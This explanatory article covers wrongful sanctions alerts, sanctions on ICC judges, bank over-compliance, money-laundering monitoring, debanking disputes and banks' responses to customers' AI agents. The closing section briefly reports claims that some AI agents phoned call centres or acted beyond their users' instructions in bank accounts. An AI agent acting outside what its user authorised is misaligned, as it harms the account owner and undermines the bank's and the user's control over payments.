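In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021), the dealer refused him credit and told him he was on the government's "terrorist list". His name only resembled that of a person on the list. TransUnion later sent him a separate letter about the match, and removed the alert after the litigation began.

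Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on the accuracy of credit files, on behalf of a class of 8,185 people with such alerts. He argued that TransUnion had not followed reasonable procedures to keep the files accurate, and that its letters had not given people their full files and a statement of their rights in the proper form. A jury awarded the class more than $60 million, and an appeals court reduced the award to about $40 million.

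On June 25, 2021, the Supreme Court reversed that judgment by five votes to four and sent the case back. It held that only someone whom a violation of the Act has "concretely harmed" may seek damages from a private company in federal court, according to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. The 1,853 class members whose reports TransUnion had sent to third parties between January and July 2011 could sue over its procedures, but the other 6,332 could not. Courthouse News quotes Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion as accepting that their files also "contained misleading OFAC alerts", but both sides had agreed before trial that no potential creditor received them in that period. On the claims about the letters, only Ramirez had shown any harm, according to the law firm Orrick (2021).

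In TransUnion v. Ramirez, the Supreme Court majority compared a misleading sanctions alert that nobody reads to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer. Justice Kagan replied in dissent that a company in the business of selling credit reports was quite likely to sell the ones containing these alerts. Her argument has some support, since TransUnion sent out reports on 23% of the class within seven months. Justice Thomas, whose dissent she joined, argued that the violation of a right Congress had given to each individual was enough to let that person sue.

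The Court did not approve of matching by name alone. The number of people who lost a purchase or a loan is unknown, because some of the businesses that received the 1,853 reports may have ignored the alerts. Under the ruling, people can't claim damages in federal court for a wrong record about them before it leaves the company that made it, which is when the record is easiest to fix.

### The judges of the International Criminal Court

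People who really are on the list can't clear themselves by giving a birth date. On August 20, 2025, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced sanctions on four officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. They were the judges Kimberly Prost of Canada and Nicolas Guillou of France, and the prosecutors Nazhat Shameem Khan and Mame Mandiaye Niang. According to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio announces sanctions against four more International Criminal Court officials*, the US government accused them of trying to investigate, arrest, detain or prosecute US or Israeli nationals "without the consent of either nation".

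The ICC had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. It had also allowed an investigation into alleged war crimes by US troops in Afghanistan. The United States and Israel have not joined the ICC, and the US government argues that the court has no right to try their nationals. Rubio called the court a "national security threat" and an "instrument for lawfare", according to Axios' *Trump administration imposes fresh sanctions on ICC officials* (2025).

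The court claims authority over crimes committed in its 125 member countries, whoever commits them. The dispute is largely over which country must consent, the accused person's or the one where the crime took place. The court called the sanctions "a flagrant attack" on the independence of an impartial judicial institution. A year later, after the US sanctioned Akane, it said that threatening judicial officials for applying the law puts "the international legal order itself" at risk, DW reported.

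Prost and two other judges, Solomy Balungi Bossa and Reine Alapini-Gansou, sued the Trump administration in June 2026. They argue that the sanctions exceed what IEEPA allows and rest on no genuine national emergency (Psaledakis, 2026, *World court judges sue Trump administration over sanctions*). They also say the sanctions are meant to punish them for past rulings and to make them put their private interests ahead of the law in future ones.

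The US then sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself on October 9, 2026, after sanctioning 17 persons under the same executive order, according to *October 9, 2026* (2026) on the specialist blog Mr. Sanctions. The stated ground was the court's jurisdiction over crimes by US nationals abroad, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). AFP's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026) quotes Rubio promising to "dismantle the ICC, piece by piece, until Americans are threatened no longer". The court called the move an "assault on the rule of law", according to AFP's *US sanctions on ICC* (2026). Anderson's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) reports that the court and its supporters have six months to respond to a US ultimatum, which gives them until April 2027.

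On November 23, 2026, a federal judge barred the government from penalising Americans who give the ICC evidence of war crimes by Israel. The ruling covers all Americans, whereas an October injunction had protected only the two groups that brought the case, according to Hurowitz (2026) in *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine*. The ruling restores some of the court's access to evidence but does not require any company to reopen an ICC judge's account.

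### Tracing the losses

Guillou told Le Monde that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts immediately, according to heise online's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA*. Corlin reports in *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge’s daily life into a nightmare* that Guillou booked a hotel in France through Expedia, a US company, and that the booking was cancelled hours later. The lawsuit by Prost and the other two judges lists lost access to credit cards, banking, travel bookings, Amazon and Google, and in some cases health insurance. The table gives the most likely cause of each loss.

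| Loss | Company involved | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Airbnb and PayPal accounts | US companies | Legal duty |
| Hotel booking in France | Expedia | Legal duty, or caution about an exemption |
| Credit cards | A bank, often European, using a US card network | The network's reach |
| Some orders from online shops | UPS, a US carrier | The carrier's legal duty |
| Dollar payments | US banks that handle dollars for foreign ones | Legal duty |
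| Transfers and accounts at non-US banks | The non-US bank | Often fear of penalties |
| Health insurance | Not public | Unclear |

Each company could find the judges on the same public list without anyone reporting them, so this is mainly a case of common cause. The sanctions also led to lost access, because a European shop with no objection to Guillou can't take his money if it accepts only Visa and Mastercard, or deliver his order if it relies on UPS. He couldn't use American Express instead, since it is also a US company.

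US companies and their foreign branches must stop serving a sanctioned person. The position of a separate European subsidiary is less clear. These sanctions do not generally bind a company incorporated in Europe just because its owner is American. But the subsidiary may depend on its parent's staff, software or payment systems, and the parent is not allowed to help it serve a sanctioned person. Closing the account in Europe is then the simplest way to keep the parent from violating the sanctions.

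### More than the law requires

Guillou says that some banks practise "over-compliance", meaning that they refuse more than the law requires. He told journalists that colleagues had lost transfers and purchases because the bank at the other end automatically declined money from a sanctioned person. If Guillou sends €500 from one French bank to another, and the payment stays in euros and doesn't pass through an American company, US law does not normally require either bank to stop it, so a bank that does has made its own decision. If he sent dollars instead, the payment would normally pass through a bank in the United States, which would have to block it.

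The fear behind such refusals has some basis. The US can penalise a foreign bank that causes an American one to break the sanctions, for instance by leaving a judge's name out of a dollar payment. The executive order also lets the government sanction foreigners who provide goods or services to someone already on the list. So a European bank that serves Guillou entirely in euros breaks no US rule, but it can't completely rule out retaliation. Almost all banks that operate internationally have close ties to the US financial system (The Express Tribune, 2026). One judge's current account earns a bank very little, so even a remote risk of losing those ties may outweigh the income. Banks reason similarly when they drop whole categories of customers.

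To judge whether a refusal went beyond what the law required, a reviewer needs to know which company refused, where it is incorporated, what currency the payment was in, and which other companies had to handle it. A bank could record these facts whenever it turns away a sanctioned person, because the reason code "sanctions" alone doesn't show whether the law required the refusal or the bank chose to refuse.

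### Licences and exemptions

OFAC can permit dealings that the sanctions would otherwise forbid. A specific licence goes to one applicant, while a general licence covers anyone who meets its conditions. On December 18, 2025, OFAC sanctioned more people linked to the court. It then issued a general licence for winding down dealings with them, which expired on January 17, 2026. It did the same for Akane in August 2026. Such a licence does not allow the relationship to continue, but a month is enough to close accounts in an orderly way, and a customer might use it to move money and retrieve files.

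According to their titles, the four general licences that accompanied the sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself cover certain transactions with the court, telecommunications and business software, pension payments, and certain ICC detainees. Such licences can keep an institution's phones and computers working, but they do not mention judges' private shopping or travel. No licence forces a company to do what it permits, so a software supplier that finds the conditions hard to interpret may still stop serving the court.

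Under IEEPA, some activities need no licence, including personal messages that transfer nothing of value and ordinary arrangements for travel between countries. The travel exemption might have covered Guillou's hotel, depending on the trip and on how OFAC reads the rule. Expedia's reasoning is not public. But a travel company that wrongly relies on the exemption is liable, while one that cancels the booking loses only a commission, so firms have little reason to rely on the exemption when its coverage is unclear.

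### What European rules can do

Guillou has asked the EU to use its blocking regulation, Regulation 2271/96, to protect the International Criminal Court. The regulation forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, and lets people who suffer losses claim compensation. The EU would have to add the sanctions on the court to the annex before the regulation could apply to them.

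Applying the EU's blocking statute would help most with over-compliance. A French bank that closed Judge Guillou's account out of fear of the US would be breaking European law, and he could sue it. He might struggle to prove the bank's motive, because firms can often end a contract without giving a reason. In a 2021 case between Bank Melli Iran and Telekom Deutschland, the EU's Court of Justice held that if the evidence suggests a company was complying with a blocked law, the company must show that it had another reason. The statute would also cover European subsidiaries of American companies, although many could not serve a judge without their parent companies' systems.

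However, the regulation can't require a company in the United States to break US law, so it would not restore a service that has no European alternative. It would also expose European banks to penalties in both the United States and Europe. A bank can ask the European Commission for permission to comply with US law if not complying would seriously damage its interests, and the banks with the most American business would have the strongest case.

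Guillou also wants Europe to build its own payment systems, including the digital euro, an electronic form of cash that the European Central Bank would issue. A judge could then pay a French hotel without using an American card network. This would not reopen an Amazon account, and it would help Guillou only if the banks offering the digital euro accepted him as a customer.

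## Closing accounts because of financial crime risk

Banks also close the accounts of people who are not on any sanctions list and have no criminal record. Laws against money laundering (disguising criminal money as honest income) require banks to know their customers, watch their payments and report anything suspicious. Banks can mostly choose whether to keep a customer who looks risky. Regulators call it "de-risking" when a bank ends or refuses service to a customer, or to a whole category of customers, to avoid a risk instead of managing it case by case. In the United States the usual word is "debanking", which people apply to almost any sudden closure or refusal.

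### From opening an account to closing it

Suppose a woman opens an account at a US bank for her café, where many customers pay in cash. The bank's procedure has seven steps:

1. The bank makes its KYC checks. It confirms who she is and who else owns the café, compares the names with sanctions lists, and asks what payments to expect.
2. It gives her a risk rating. Cash, foreign transfers and some types of business raise the rating.
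3. It asks her to renew her documents and answers from time to time, more often if her rating is high. If she misses the letter, the bank may restrict the account without suspecting her of anything.
4. Software compares her transactions with fixed rules and with what she and similar businesses normally do. Anything unusual produces an alert, the banks' word for a flag.
5. An analyst reads the alert and either dismisses it or passes it to an investigator, who may ask her what a payment was for.
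6. If the suspicion remains, the bank sends a suspicious activity report (SAR) to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, usually within 30 days.
7. The bank decides whether to keep her as a customer. Filing a report does not oblige it to close the account.

US banks must also report every cash transaction above $10,000, and it is a crime to split up deposits to avoid the report. Suppose the café owner deposits about $9,500 every Friday because her insurance covers no more than $10,000 in cash on the premises. The software detects the same pattern that a criminal's deposits would produce. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says transactions just under $10,000 are one of the most common reasons for a SAR.

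Banks can file several reports about the same habit. Under earlier FinCEN guidance, they filed again if the activity continued after 90 days, so the café owner could have three or four reports against her within a year, all about the same Friday deposits. Cato argues that banks close the accounts of customers who collect too many reports. A bank that does this may be counting one piece of weak evidence several times, as a company does when it treats a shared address and a shared tablet as separate proof.

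JD Supra's *Suspicious Activity Reports* summarises newer FinCEN guidance, under which banks are no longer expected to review the customer separately after each report and can rely on their ordinary monitoring instead. This should save work, but ordinary monitoring will still flag the Friday deposits. It would help more if the investigator asked about them once and recorded the answer where the next analyst could see it.

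### How many alerts lead anywhere

The best-known count of alerts dates from 2017. It comes from a survey of 19 banks published in 2018 by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks. The last row below is an estimate that applies the median follow-up rate among the banks that tracked it, 4%, to all the reports.

| Stage | Number in 2017 | Per 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that banks reviewed | about 16 million | 1,000 |
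| SARs that banks filed | about 640,000 | 40 |
| SARs that law enforcement followed up | about 26,000 | 1.6 |

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) has newer figures, which start from reports rather than alerts. Banks and other firms filed 4.8 million SARs in the year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. About 20,000 of them, or roughly one in 240, named people under investigation in five FBI programmes covering areas such as complex financial crime, drugs and terrorism. The FBI also arrested 5,957 people with some connection to reports from financial firms, though those reports include the automatic ones on large cash transactions.

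The figures measure how much work the system produces for each case the police pursue. They don't mean that 99.6% of SARs accuse innocent people. Other agencies also use the reports, and 464 of them can search FinCEN's database. Police may ignore a correct report because the sum is small or they have too few investigators, and they may follow up an incorrect one and clear the customer. An analyst who dismisses an alert may have missed a real crime. As with closed accounts, only a thorough check of a random sample would show the system's precision.

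The reports can also be useful without starting a case. In fiscal 2025, 88.6% of the cases opened by criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax authority, involved a main suspect who already appeared in at least one report from a financial firm. Only 11.7% of their investigations began with such a report. In most cases, then, investigators had another reason to look at the person and could use information a firm had already reported. This is a good reason to keep reports on file, but it does little to justify closing an account because of one.

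Neither set of figures counts closed accounts, so they can't show how many customers lose their bank at the end of the funnel.

Suspicion can also spread between banks. When police reasonably suspect someone of money laundering or terrorism, FinCEN can ask financial firms across the country to search for that person's accounts and transactions. In fiscal 2025 it sent 1,065 such requests covering 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses, around nine per subject. Separately, more than 7,200 firms have registered to share suspicions with one another, and about 65,000 suspicious activity reports mentioned this sharing. A match doesn't require a bank to close an account, but the bank then knows that someone else suspects its customer.

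### Why banks give no reason

US law forbids banks from showing customers a suspicious activity report (SAR) about them or revealing that one exists. In the UK, telling a customer about a report can be a crime called tipping off, punishable by up to two years in prison. A suspect who learns of a report could move the money or destroy evidence. Disclosure could also endanger the bank employees who file reports and discourage banks from filing them.

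Banks have a reason not to explain any closures if they need to keep some suspicious activity reports (SARs) secret. If a bank explained every closure except those that followed a SAR, customers could infer that an unexplained closure meant a SAR had been filed. A standard letter that gives no reason avoids this, but a customer whose account was closed over an expired passport may get the same letter as a suspected money launderer.

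UK banks may also have to stop a payment without telling the customer why. A bank that suspects it is about to move criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent, and the agency has seven working days to refuse. A refusal starts a further 31 days in which investigators can seek a court order. Meanwhile, the customer may be unable to pay rent and may be told only that the bank is "carrying out checks".

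In September 2026, US regulators made clear that the law allows banks to explain much more to customers than they usually do. The Federal Reserve, FDIC, FinCEN, NCUA and OCC's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) explains that suspicious activity reports are secret but the facts behind them are not. A bank may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of a transaction, ask where the money came from, and say that it is closing an account over suspected fraud, even if a well-informed customer could guess from the facts that a report exists.

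The café owner's bank could therefore have asked about her deposits before closing the account, though it didn't have to. According to the law firm Sidley, the statement doesn't require banks to explain closures, but they can no longer cite SAR secrecy as their reason for not doing so. A bank might still prefer to say nothing, since any explanation gives the customer something to dispute.

### What a small customer costs

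FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, nearly all of it on TD Bank. The US Justice Department found that TD had left trillions of dollars in transactions unmonitored, and that three money laundering networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

As with sanctions, a bank has little to lose by turning away a small customer like the café owner, and monitoring her also costs money. Suppose her account earns the bank $120 a year, and reviewing each alert costs $50. With three alerts a year, the bank loses $30 on her even if its analysts clear her every time. A 1 in 10,000 chance that she will contribute to a $5 million penalty adds an expected cost of $500, more than four years of income from the account. The bank can therefore close her account without believing that she has done anything wrong.

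The same reasoning applies to whole categories of customers. A bank might have 50 money-transfer companies as customers, each bringing in $10,000 a year, or $500,000 altogether. If monitoring them to its regulator's satisfaction requires a team of specialists costing $800,000 a year, the bank will save money by dropping all 50. An honest company can't prevent this by keeping perfect records, because most of the cost does not depend on its conduct.

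In a similar case in 2015, companies that sent money from the United States to Somalia lost their accounts at one bank. Cato reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had ordered the bank to close the accounts unless it could reasonably ensure that customers' money was legitimate. The bank decided that the extra supervision cost too much.

Individual bank investigators face the same pressure, according to Mariola Marzouk, an industry insider. She told AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, that they "choose to err on the safe side" because they fear blame if a money laundering case emerges later. An investigator who closes an honest customer's account will probably never learn of the mistake.

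### Atilio Andrade and Koffi Agodjro

Atilio Andrade, an Ecuadorian, ran a small business in Valencia, Spain, that sent customers' money abroad. His bank blocked the accounts he used for it and never told him why. He moved to a second bank, which froze his accounts almost immediately. AlgorithmWatch's *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?*, based on an investigation with the news agency AFP, reports that he spent months asking questions before he learned that the second bank had wrongly recorded his money transfers as currency exchange.

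An expert told the investigators that currency exchange counts as high-risk and that this might have caused the repeated freezes. If so, the mistake was in the risk rating, made before the monitoring software checked any payments. Human review of the alerts would not have helped unless someone also questioned the rating.

The first bank denied using AI to close accounts. After AlgorithmWatch obtained compliance documents showing that the bank used automated systems to detect possible money laundering, the bank said that algorithms did play a part but that a person always made the final decision. Both statements may be accurate if the bank's denial referred only to the final decision. Andrade still cannot find out whether that person had any information that the software lacked.

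Koffi Agodjro, an imam in France, was working as a chaplain at the 2024 Paris Olympics when he discovered that his mosque's bank had closed its account without explanation. France's interior ministry told him that this was not an isolated case, and AlgorithmWatch found that other Muslim groups repeatedly had to open accounts at new banks.

AlgorithmWatch calls such errors very common, but its two main cases can't establish how common they are. It also acknowledges it could not confirm whether an algorithm caused either closure. Jacques Sudre, chief compliance officer at La Banque Postale, told the investigators that between 17,000 and 20,000 people in Paris alone review alerts for banks, and argued that they keep errors down. But the number of reviewers doesn't show how often they overrule the software. Andrade's two-year struggle is mainly evidence of how hard it is to correct a mistake.

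### Bank of America's fraud filter

The 2022 US action against Bank of America shows the role of automation more clearly, because regulators could examine the bank's internal operations. The bank had contracts with 12 states to pay unemployment and other benefits onto prepaid debit cards. Claims and fraud both rose sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic. The US Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraudsters took at least $100 billion from pandemic unemployment programmes.

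If a cardholder sent the bank a notice of error about a theft or other mistake, the bank had to investigate. In autumn 2020, it began relying solely on an automated filter for these investigations, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) case summary, *Bank of America, N.A*. According to the consent order, CFPB (2022), the bank used the filter from September 28, 2020 to June 8, 2021.

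The filter used a simple set of flags, and a match automatically froze the account. Someone who reported stolen benefits could therefore lose access to the rest. The bank also applied the filter to old cases and denied some claims it had already investigated and paid, as the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* describes. The CFPB found that the freezes harmed thousands of legitimate cardholders and that the bank made it very difficult for them to unfreeze their cards.

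The bank agreed to compensate people it had wrongly cut off and to pay penalties of $100 million to the CFPB and $125 million to the OCC. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Fines Large National Bank*. The bank was looking for benefit fraud, not money laundering, but the case shows that regulators can also punish a bank for blocking too many people. They could do so partly because the law gave cardholders a right to an investigation, whereas customers have no comparable right to keep an account that a bank chooses to close.

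### How card rules reached game developers

In card payments, a company may have to apply the risk rules of businesses it has never dealt with. In July 2025, Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, published an open letter asking payment companies to stop serving game platforms that sold games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse. Within days Steam, the large PC games shop owned by Valve, removed many adult games and banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors or of the card networks and banks behind them. On July 24 itch.io, a smaller site for independent developers, hid all its adult work from search, including thousands of pages nobody had complained about, while it reviewed the rules.

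Mastercard responded on August 1 that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game platforms. It said it allowed all lawful purchases but required merchants to have controls against unlawful ones, including illegal adult content. Visa said it made no moral judgements about legal purchases but required extra safeguards from banks whose merchants faced a higher risk of illegal activity.

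Valve gave a different account, saying that Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly and had communicated with payment processors and acquirers instead. Valve told the processors that its policy was to sell legal games. They rejected this, citing a Mastercard rule against transactions that are illegal or that, in Mastercard's sole discretion, may damage its goodwill.

These accounts are compatible if the decision developed in stages:

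1. Mastercard's rule covers some legal sales as well as illegal ones, without listing which.
2. Mastercard can penalise an acquirer over its merchants, so the acquirer has reason to read the rule broadly.
3. The processor needs the acquirer, and tells Valve that selling only legal games is not enough.
4. Valve needs card payments for every game it sells, so it bans anything that "may violate" the rules.
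5. A developer loses a game without having broken any rule that Mastercard has explained.

Mastercard can truthfully say that it never judged the game, and Valve that it had little choice. The messages between Mastercard, the acquirers and the processors are not public, so it is unclear who first asked for the removals. The vagueness of the rule was probably a major cause, since each company along the chain had to guess what the next would tolerate.

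Itch.io said that Stripe, one of its payment processors, could not support sexually explicit content because of restrictions from Stripe's banking partners. Free adult games soon began returning to itch.io's search pages, but paid ones had to wait. regreport.info's *OCC says 9 biggest supervised banks engaged in ‘debanking’; more to come* (2025) reports that the OCC listed adult entertainment among the sectors that large US banks had restricted.

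A campaign against a few games therefore affected many others. A clearer rule would have let Valve remove only the games it covered. Some of the complaints concerned content that may be illegal in certain countries, so a payment company has a legitimate interest in how a shop checks its stock. But it can review those checks without an open-ended rule about goodwill.

### Who loses accounts

Official evidence shows which groups are affected more clearly than how many people are. The European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, found in 2022 that de-risking affected asylum seekers, charities and smaller payment firms, among others. Asylum seekers may lack standard documents, and charities may send money to war zones, so both can have trouble at the first two steps of the procedure even when they are honest.

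The UK's Financial Conduct Authority asked 34 firms in 2023 why they had closed accounts. The most common reasons were inactivity and concerns about financial crime. No firm reported closing an account mainly because of a customer's political views. This is useful evidence, but the firms supplied the reasons themselves, and a bank that had closed an account over a customer's political views would be unlikely to record that reason.

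In the United States, the Government Accountability Office found that anti-money laundering rules required banks near the border with Mexico to monitor accounts more intensively. This made even honest customers in border towns more expensive to serve. Banks eventually closed branches and accounts there, according to Cato.

Immigrants may now face a similar problem nationwide. In June, *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026) reported that more than 20,000 consumers had abruptly lost their accounts in recent months. Experts said the banks were responding to the Trump administration's immigration policies, but this is an informed guess because the banks' own reasons are not available.

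Cato cites research in which Muslims were more than twice as likely as the general public to have problems with financial institutions, often because of international transfers or words that the software flagged. Cato thinks geography is a more likely cause than religion. That may be right, though a customer in Agodjro's position would notice little difference. A bank that treats transfers to certain countries as suspicious can burden one religious group far more than others, even if nobody at the bank considers religion.

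### Politics, regulation, cost or crime

In the United States, the debate about debanking is largely about why banks close accounts. President Trump has long accused banks of closing conservatives' accounts because of their beliefs, and in August 2025 he signed an executive order, "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans", directing regulators to investigate. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) published its full findings on October 14, 2026, after reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints and 420,000 pages of documents from the nine largest banks it supervises.

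Some cases are hard to explain without politics. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) reports that PNC refused a credit line to a media company in 2021 after employees objected to its conservative owners. One employee called the owners' public views "very contrary to PNC's beliefs/values". JPMorgan Chase repeatedly turned down a conservative retailer, and employees later removed references to the retailer's politics from internal records. Capital One declined both a gun rights group and organisations that supported abortion rights.

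The OCC concluded that all nine banks had policies that "may have led" to refusals over beliefs or lawful business, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). That is more cautious than the claim by Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, that the report was "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination. Many of the policies concerned industries such as coal, tobacco and firearms, which a bank might avoid for political, commercial or environmental reasons. The OCC also acknowledged that it could not measure how widespread debanking was, and that not every case showed politics causing a refusal. TD Bank, for instance, worried about an anti-immigration group's views, but the group withdrew its loan application because it did not qualify.

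Cato argues that political closures are almost nonexistent, relying partly on a Reuters review of 8,361 complaints about closed accounts. Only 35 of them contained the words "politics", "religion", "conservative" or "Christian". This is a weak test because a complaint about the closure of a mosque's or gun shop's account might use none of those words, and customers who aren't told why their account was closed can't report a political reason. The bank documents are much better evidence of motive, but the OCC's examples are few and not a random sample. The two sources suggest that political refusals happen but make up a small share of all closures.

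Cato considers government pressure the main cause of account closures. One of its examples is Operation Choke Point, a Justice Department campaign against fraud that spread to lawful businesses such as payday lenders and gun shops. Another is a set of letters in which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, told banks to pause cryptocurrency business. Cato also counts closures that result indirectly from the cost of complying with regulations. Government pressure explains a lot, but Cato defines it so broadly that almost any closure could qualify. For example, Cato attributes the 2021 closure of Trump Organization accounts to government pressure because Trump was under investigation at the time, but this shows only that a bank could have been worried about the investigations.

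Banks have some reason to favour this explanation too, since it makes regulators responsible. JPMorgan told Axios that years of scrutiny had made the industry too cautious. But cost and regulation are hard to separate. A bank that drops the café owner to save $30 a year is making a business decision, but most of the cost comes from reviewing alerts, which the law requires.

Sometimes the risk is real, or the bank at least has good reason to ask questions. In 2023 Bank of America closed accounts connected with Indigenous Advance, a Christian ministry working in Uganda, and supporters accused the bank of religious discrimination. One account later turned out to serve a debt-collection business in Uganda that the group had not disclosed, which a bank could reasonably object to whatever the customer's faith.

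Capital One similarly says that a money laundering review led it to close roughly 385 accounts linked to the Trump Organization in 2021. According to Cushing (2026), in *debanking*, the Trump Organization says the bank invented that reason afterwards to hide its wish to distance itself from Trump after the Capitol riot. A real alert would not entirely settle the dispute, because a bank might pursue an alert about an unwelcome customer that it would dismiss for anyone else. The fairest test would be to check how many other accounts with similar alerts the bank kept open.

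The OCC accepts that anti-money laundering duties can justify a refusal, but warns that banks may use them as a "pretext". The secrecy of suspicious activity reports (SARs) makes it hard for customers to challenge such a pretext, and for a bank with a good reason to defend itself in public.

### After the fair banking order

Regulators used to consider reputation risk, the danger that bad publicity about a customer will harm the bank, when they examined banks. The clearest result of the 2025 order is a rule that the OCC and FDIC adopted in April 2026. It prohibits the two agencies from criticising a bank for reputation risk, or from encouraging it to close accounts because of a customer's political or religious views (OCC, 2026). The rule took effect on June 9, according to Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026).

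The credit union regulator followed with a similar rule in June. The Federal Reserve proposed its own in February, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026), but the September joint statement on SARs listed final rules only for the other three agencies.

These rules restrain only regulators, so a bank can still decide for itself that a customer is bad for its image, although doing so now carries more risk. The Small Business Administration has told lenders to stop debanking and reinstate customers, and the Federal Trade Commission has sent warning letters to major payment networks. Ni (2026) reported in *DOJ subpoenas banks in widening Trump campaign against debanking* that in June 2026 federal prosecutors sought records and account closure data from banks. The OCC is considering further changes because Gould doubts that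 the banks' own reforms will be enough.

Banks can now get into trouble both for closing a political group's account and for keeping a money launderer's. The rules on reputation risk don't help the café owner, whose problem is a pattern of cash deposits. Banks may become more careful about closing the accounts of well-known political customers, who can sue or complain to Washington, while still dropping small customers who can't.

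Trump sued JPMorgan in January 2026, alleging that it had closed his accounts for political reasons, which the bank denies. *Capital One and JPMorgan bet that fighting Trump may be safer* (Anand and Stempel, 2026) reports that in September both banks were still fighting the claims against them instead of settling. If either case reaches the exchange of evidence, it could produce the bank's internal record of why it closed the account, which almost no ordinary customer obtains.

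## Deciding whether to let an AI agent in

Banks that monitor accounts for theft and money laundering now also have to deal with customers' AI agents. Suppose a woman gives an agent her banking password and asks it to pay her electricity bill. The agent runs on a rented computer in a data centre, so the bank receives the correct password from a device and internet address she has never used. The agent opens pages at regular intervals, goes straight to the payment form, and may do this at four in the morning.

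A customer's AI agent would look much the same to a fraud system as a thief running a script with a bought password. Fraud systems treat the signals both produce as suspicious because, until recently, few honest customers produced them. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks don't help tell the two apart, since they establish who opened the account, not who is using it today.

Some agents stand out less. The agent in Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, works inside the browser on the customer's own computer. A bank would see her usual device and internet address, and might notice only the unusual timing.

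Agents can also mislead systems that link accounts. If one company's agents serve 10,000 customers from the same few hundred computers, those customers appear to share devices with one another and with any fraudster who uses the same agent. A bank that treated these links as evidence could suspect thousands of unrelated customers because of one fraudster.

### Why "is this a human?" no longer works

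Suppose a bank flags every automated login. If thieves' scripts make 200 logins a day and customers' agents make 20, the bank's precision, or the share of flagged logins that come from thieves, is 200 out of 220, or about 91%. If customers' agents later make 5,000 logins a day, precision falls to 200 out of 5,200, or about 4%, even though the bank detects automation as well as before.

Under the example figures used earlier for flags, a precision of 4% would justify an extra identity check but not pausing some features for even one day. The check must also reach the owner herself, so a code sent by email proves little if the agent can read her mailbox.

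Looking for humans also misses thieves who type in stolen passwords themselves. There are four possibilities:

| | The owner authorised the action | The owner did not authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| A person is at the keyboard | A customer pays a bill | A thief uses a stolen password |
| Software is acting | A customer's agent pays a bill | A thief's script, or an agent that exceeds its instructions |

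A puzzle designed to stop software only separates people from software (the rows of this table), but the bank needs to separate authorised actions from unauthorised ones (the columns). It should therefore ask who authorised each action, and within what limits. Asking only at login isn't enough, because a customer may have let an agent check her balance without agreeing to a transfer.

### The banks' restrictions in October 2026

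On October 14, 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let outside agents move money or pay bills from customers' accounts (PYMNTS, *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). The same day, Bank of America told CNBC it was limiting agents' access to deposits until it had worked out who is liable for payments agents authorise (Albu, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, 2026). Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab took the same position within a week (PYMNTS, *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). Schwab was blocking Muse, an assistant Meta had launched in September, dozens of times a week.

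The best-known report is *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on October 22. Mills wrote that major banks were detecting unauthorised outside agents in customers' accounts. Her unnamed sources said that in most cases the customer had given the agent permission and a password, which most banks' rules forbid. Some banks had also seen agents phone call centres or apparently act independently of their users' instructions. Mills named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk, and reported that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents.

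Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". This is compatible with the rest of the Axios report, since an agent using a password its owner supplied is not necessarily rogue. The claim that agents acted on their own is much weaker. Mills' own sources said that many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity, so agents that seemed to act independently may have been following instructions the bank never saw. Four days later, Beliūnas (2026) noted in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that nobody had verified the most alarming claims and that the blocks had started before the Axios report.

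The banks have good reasons for caution even if no agent has gone rogue. An agent that misunderstands an instruction can send money that is hard to recover, and it is unclear who should bear the loss. US law limits what consumers can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers, but the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, warns that this limit may not apply when a customer has given someone else her card or payment credentials. According to Beliūnas, Wells Fargo's policy since November 24 has been to treat an agent's actions as the customer's own.

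A customer who shares a password with an AI agent may have to pay for the agent's mistakes. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect disputes over how consumer protection law applies. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' policies on liability for agents were unfair.

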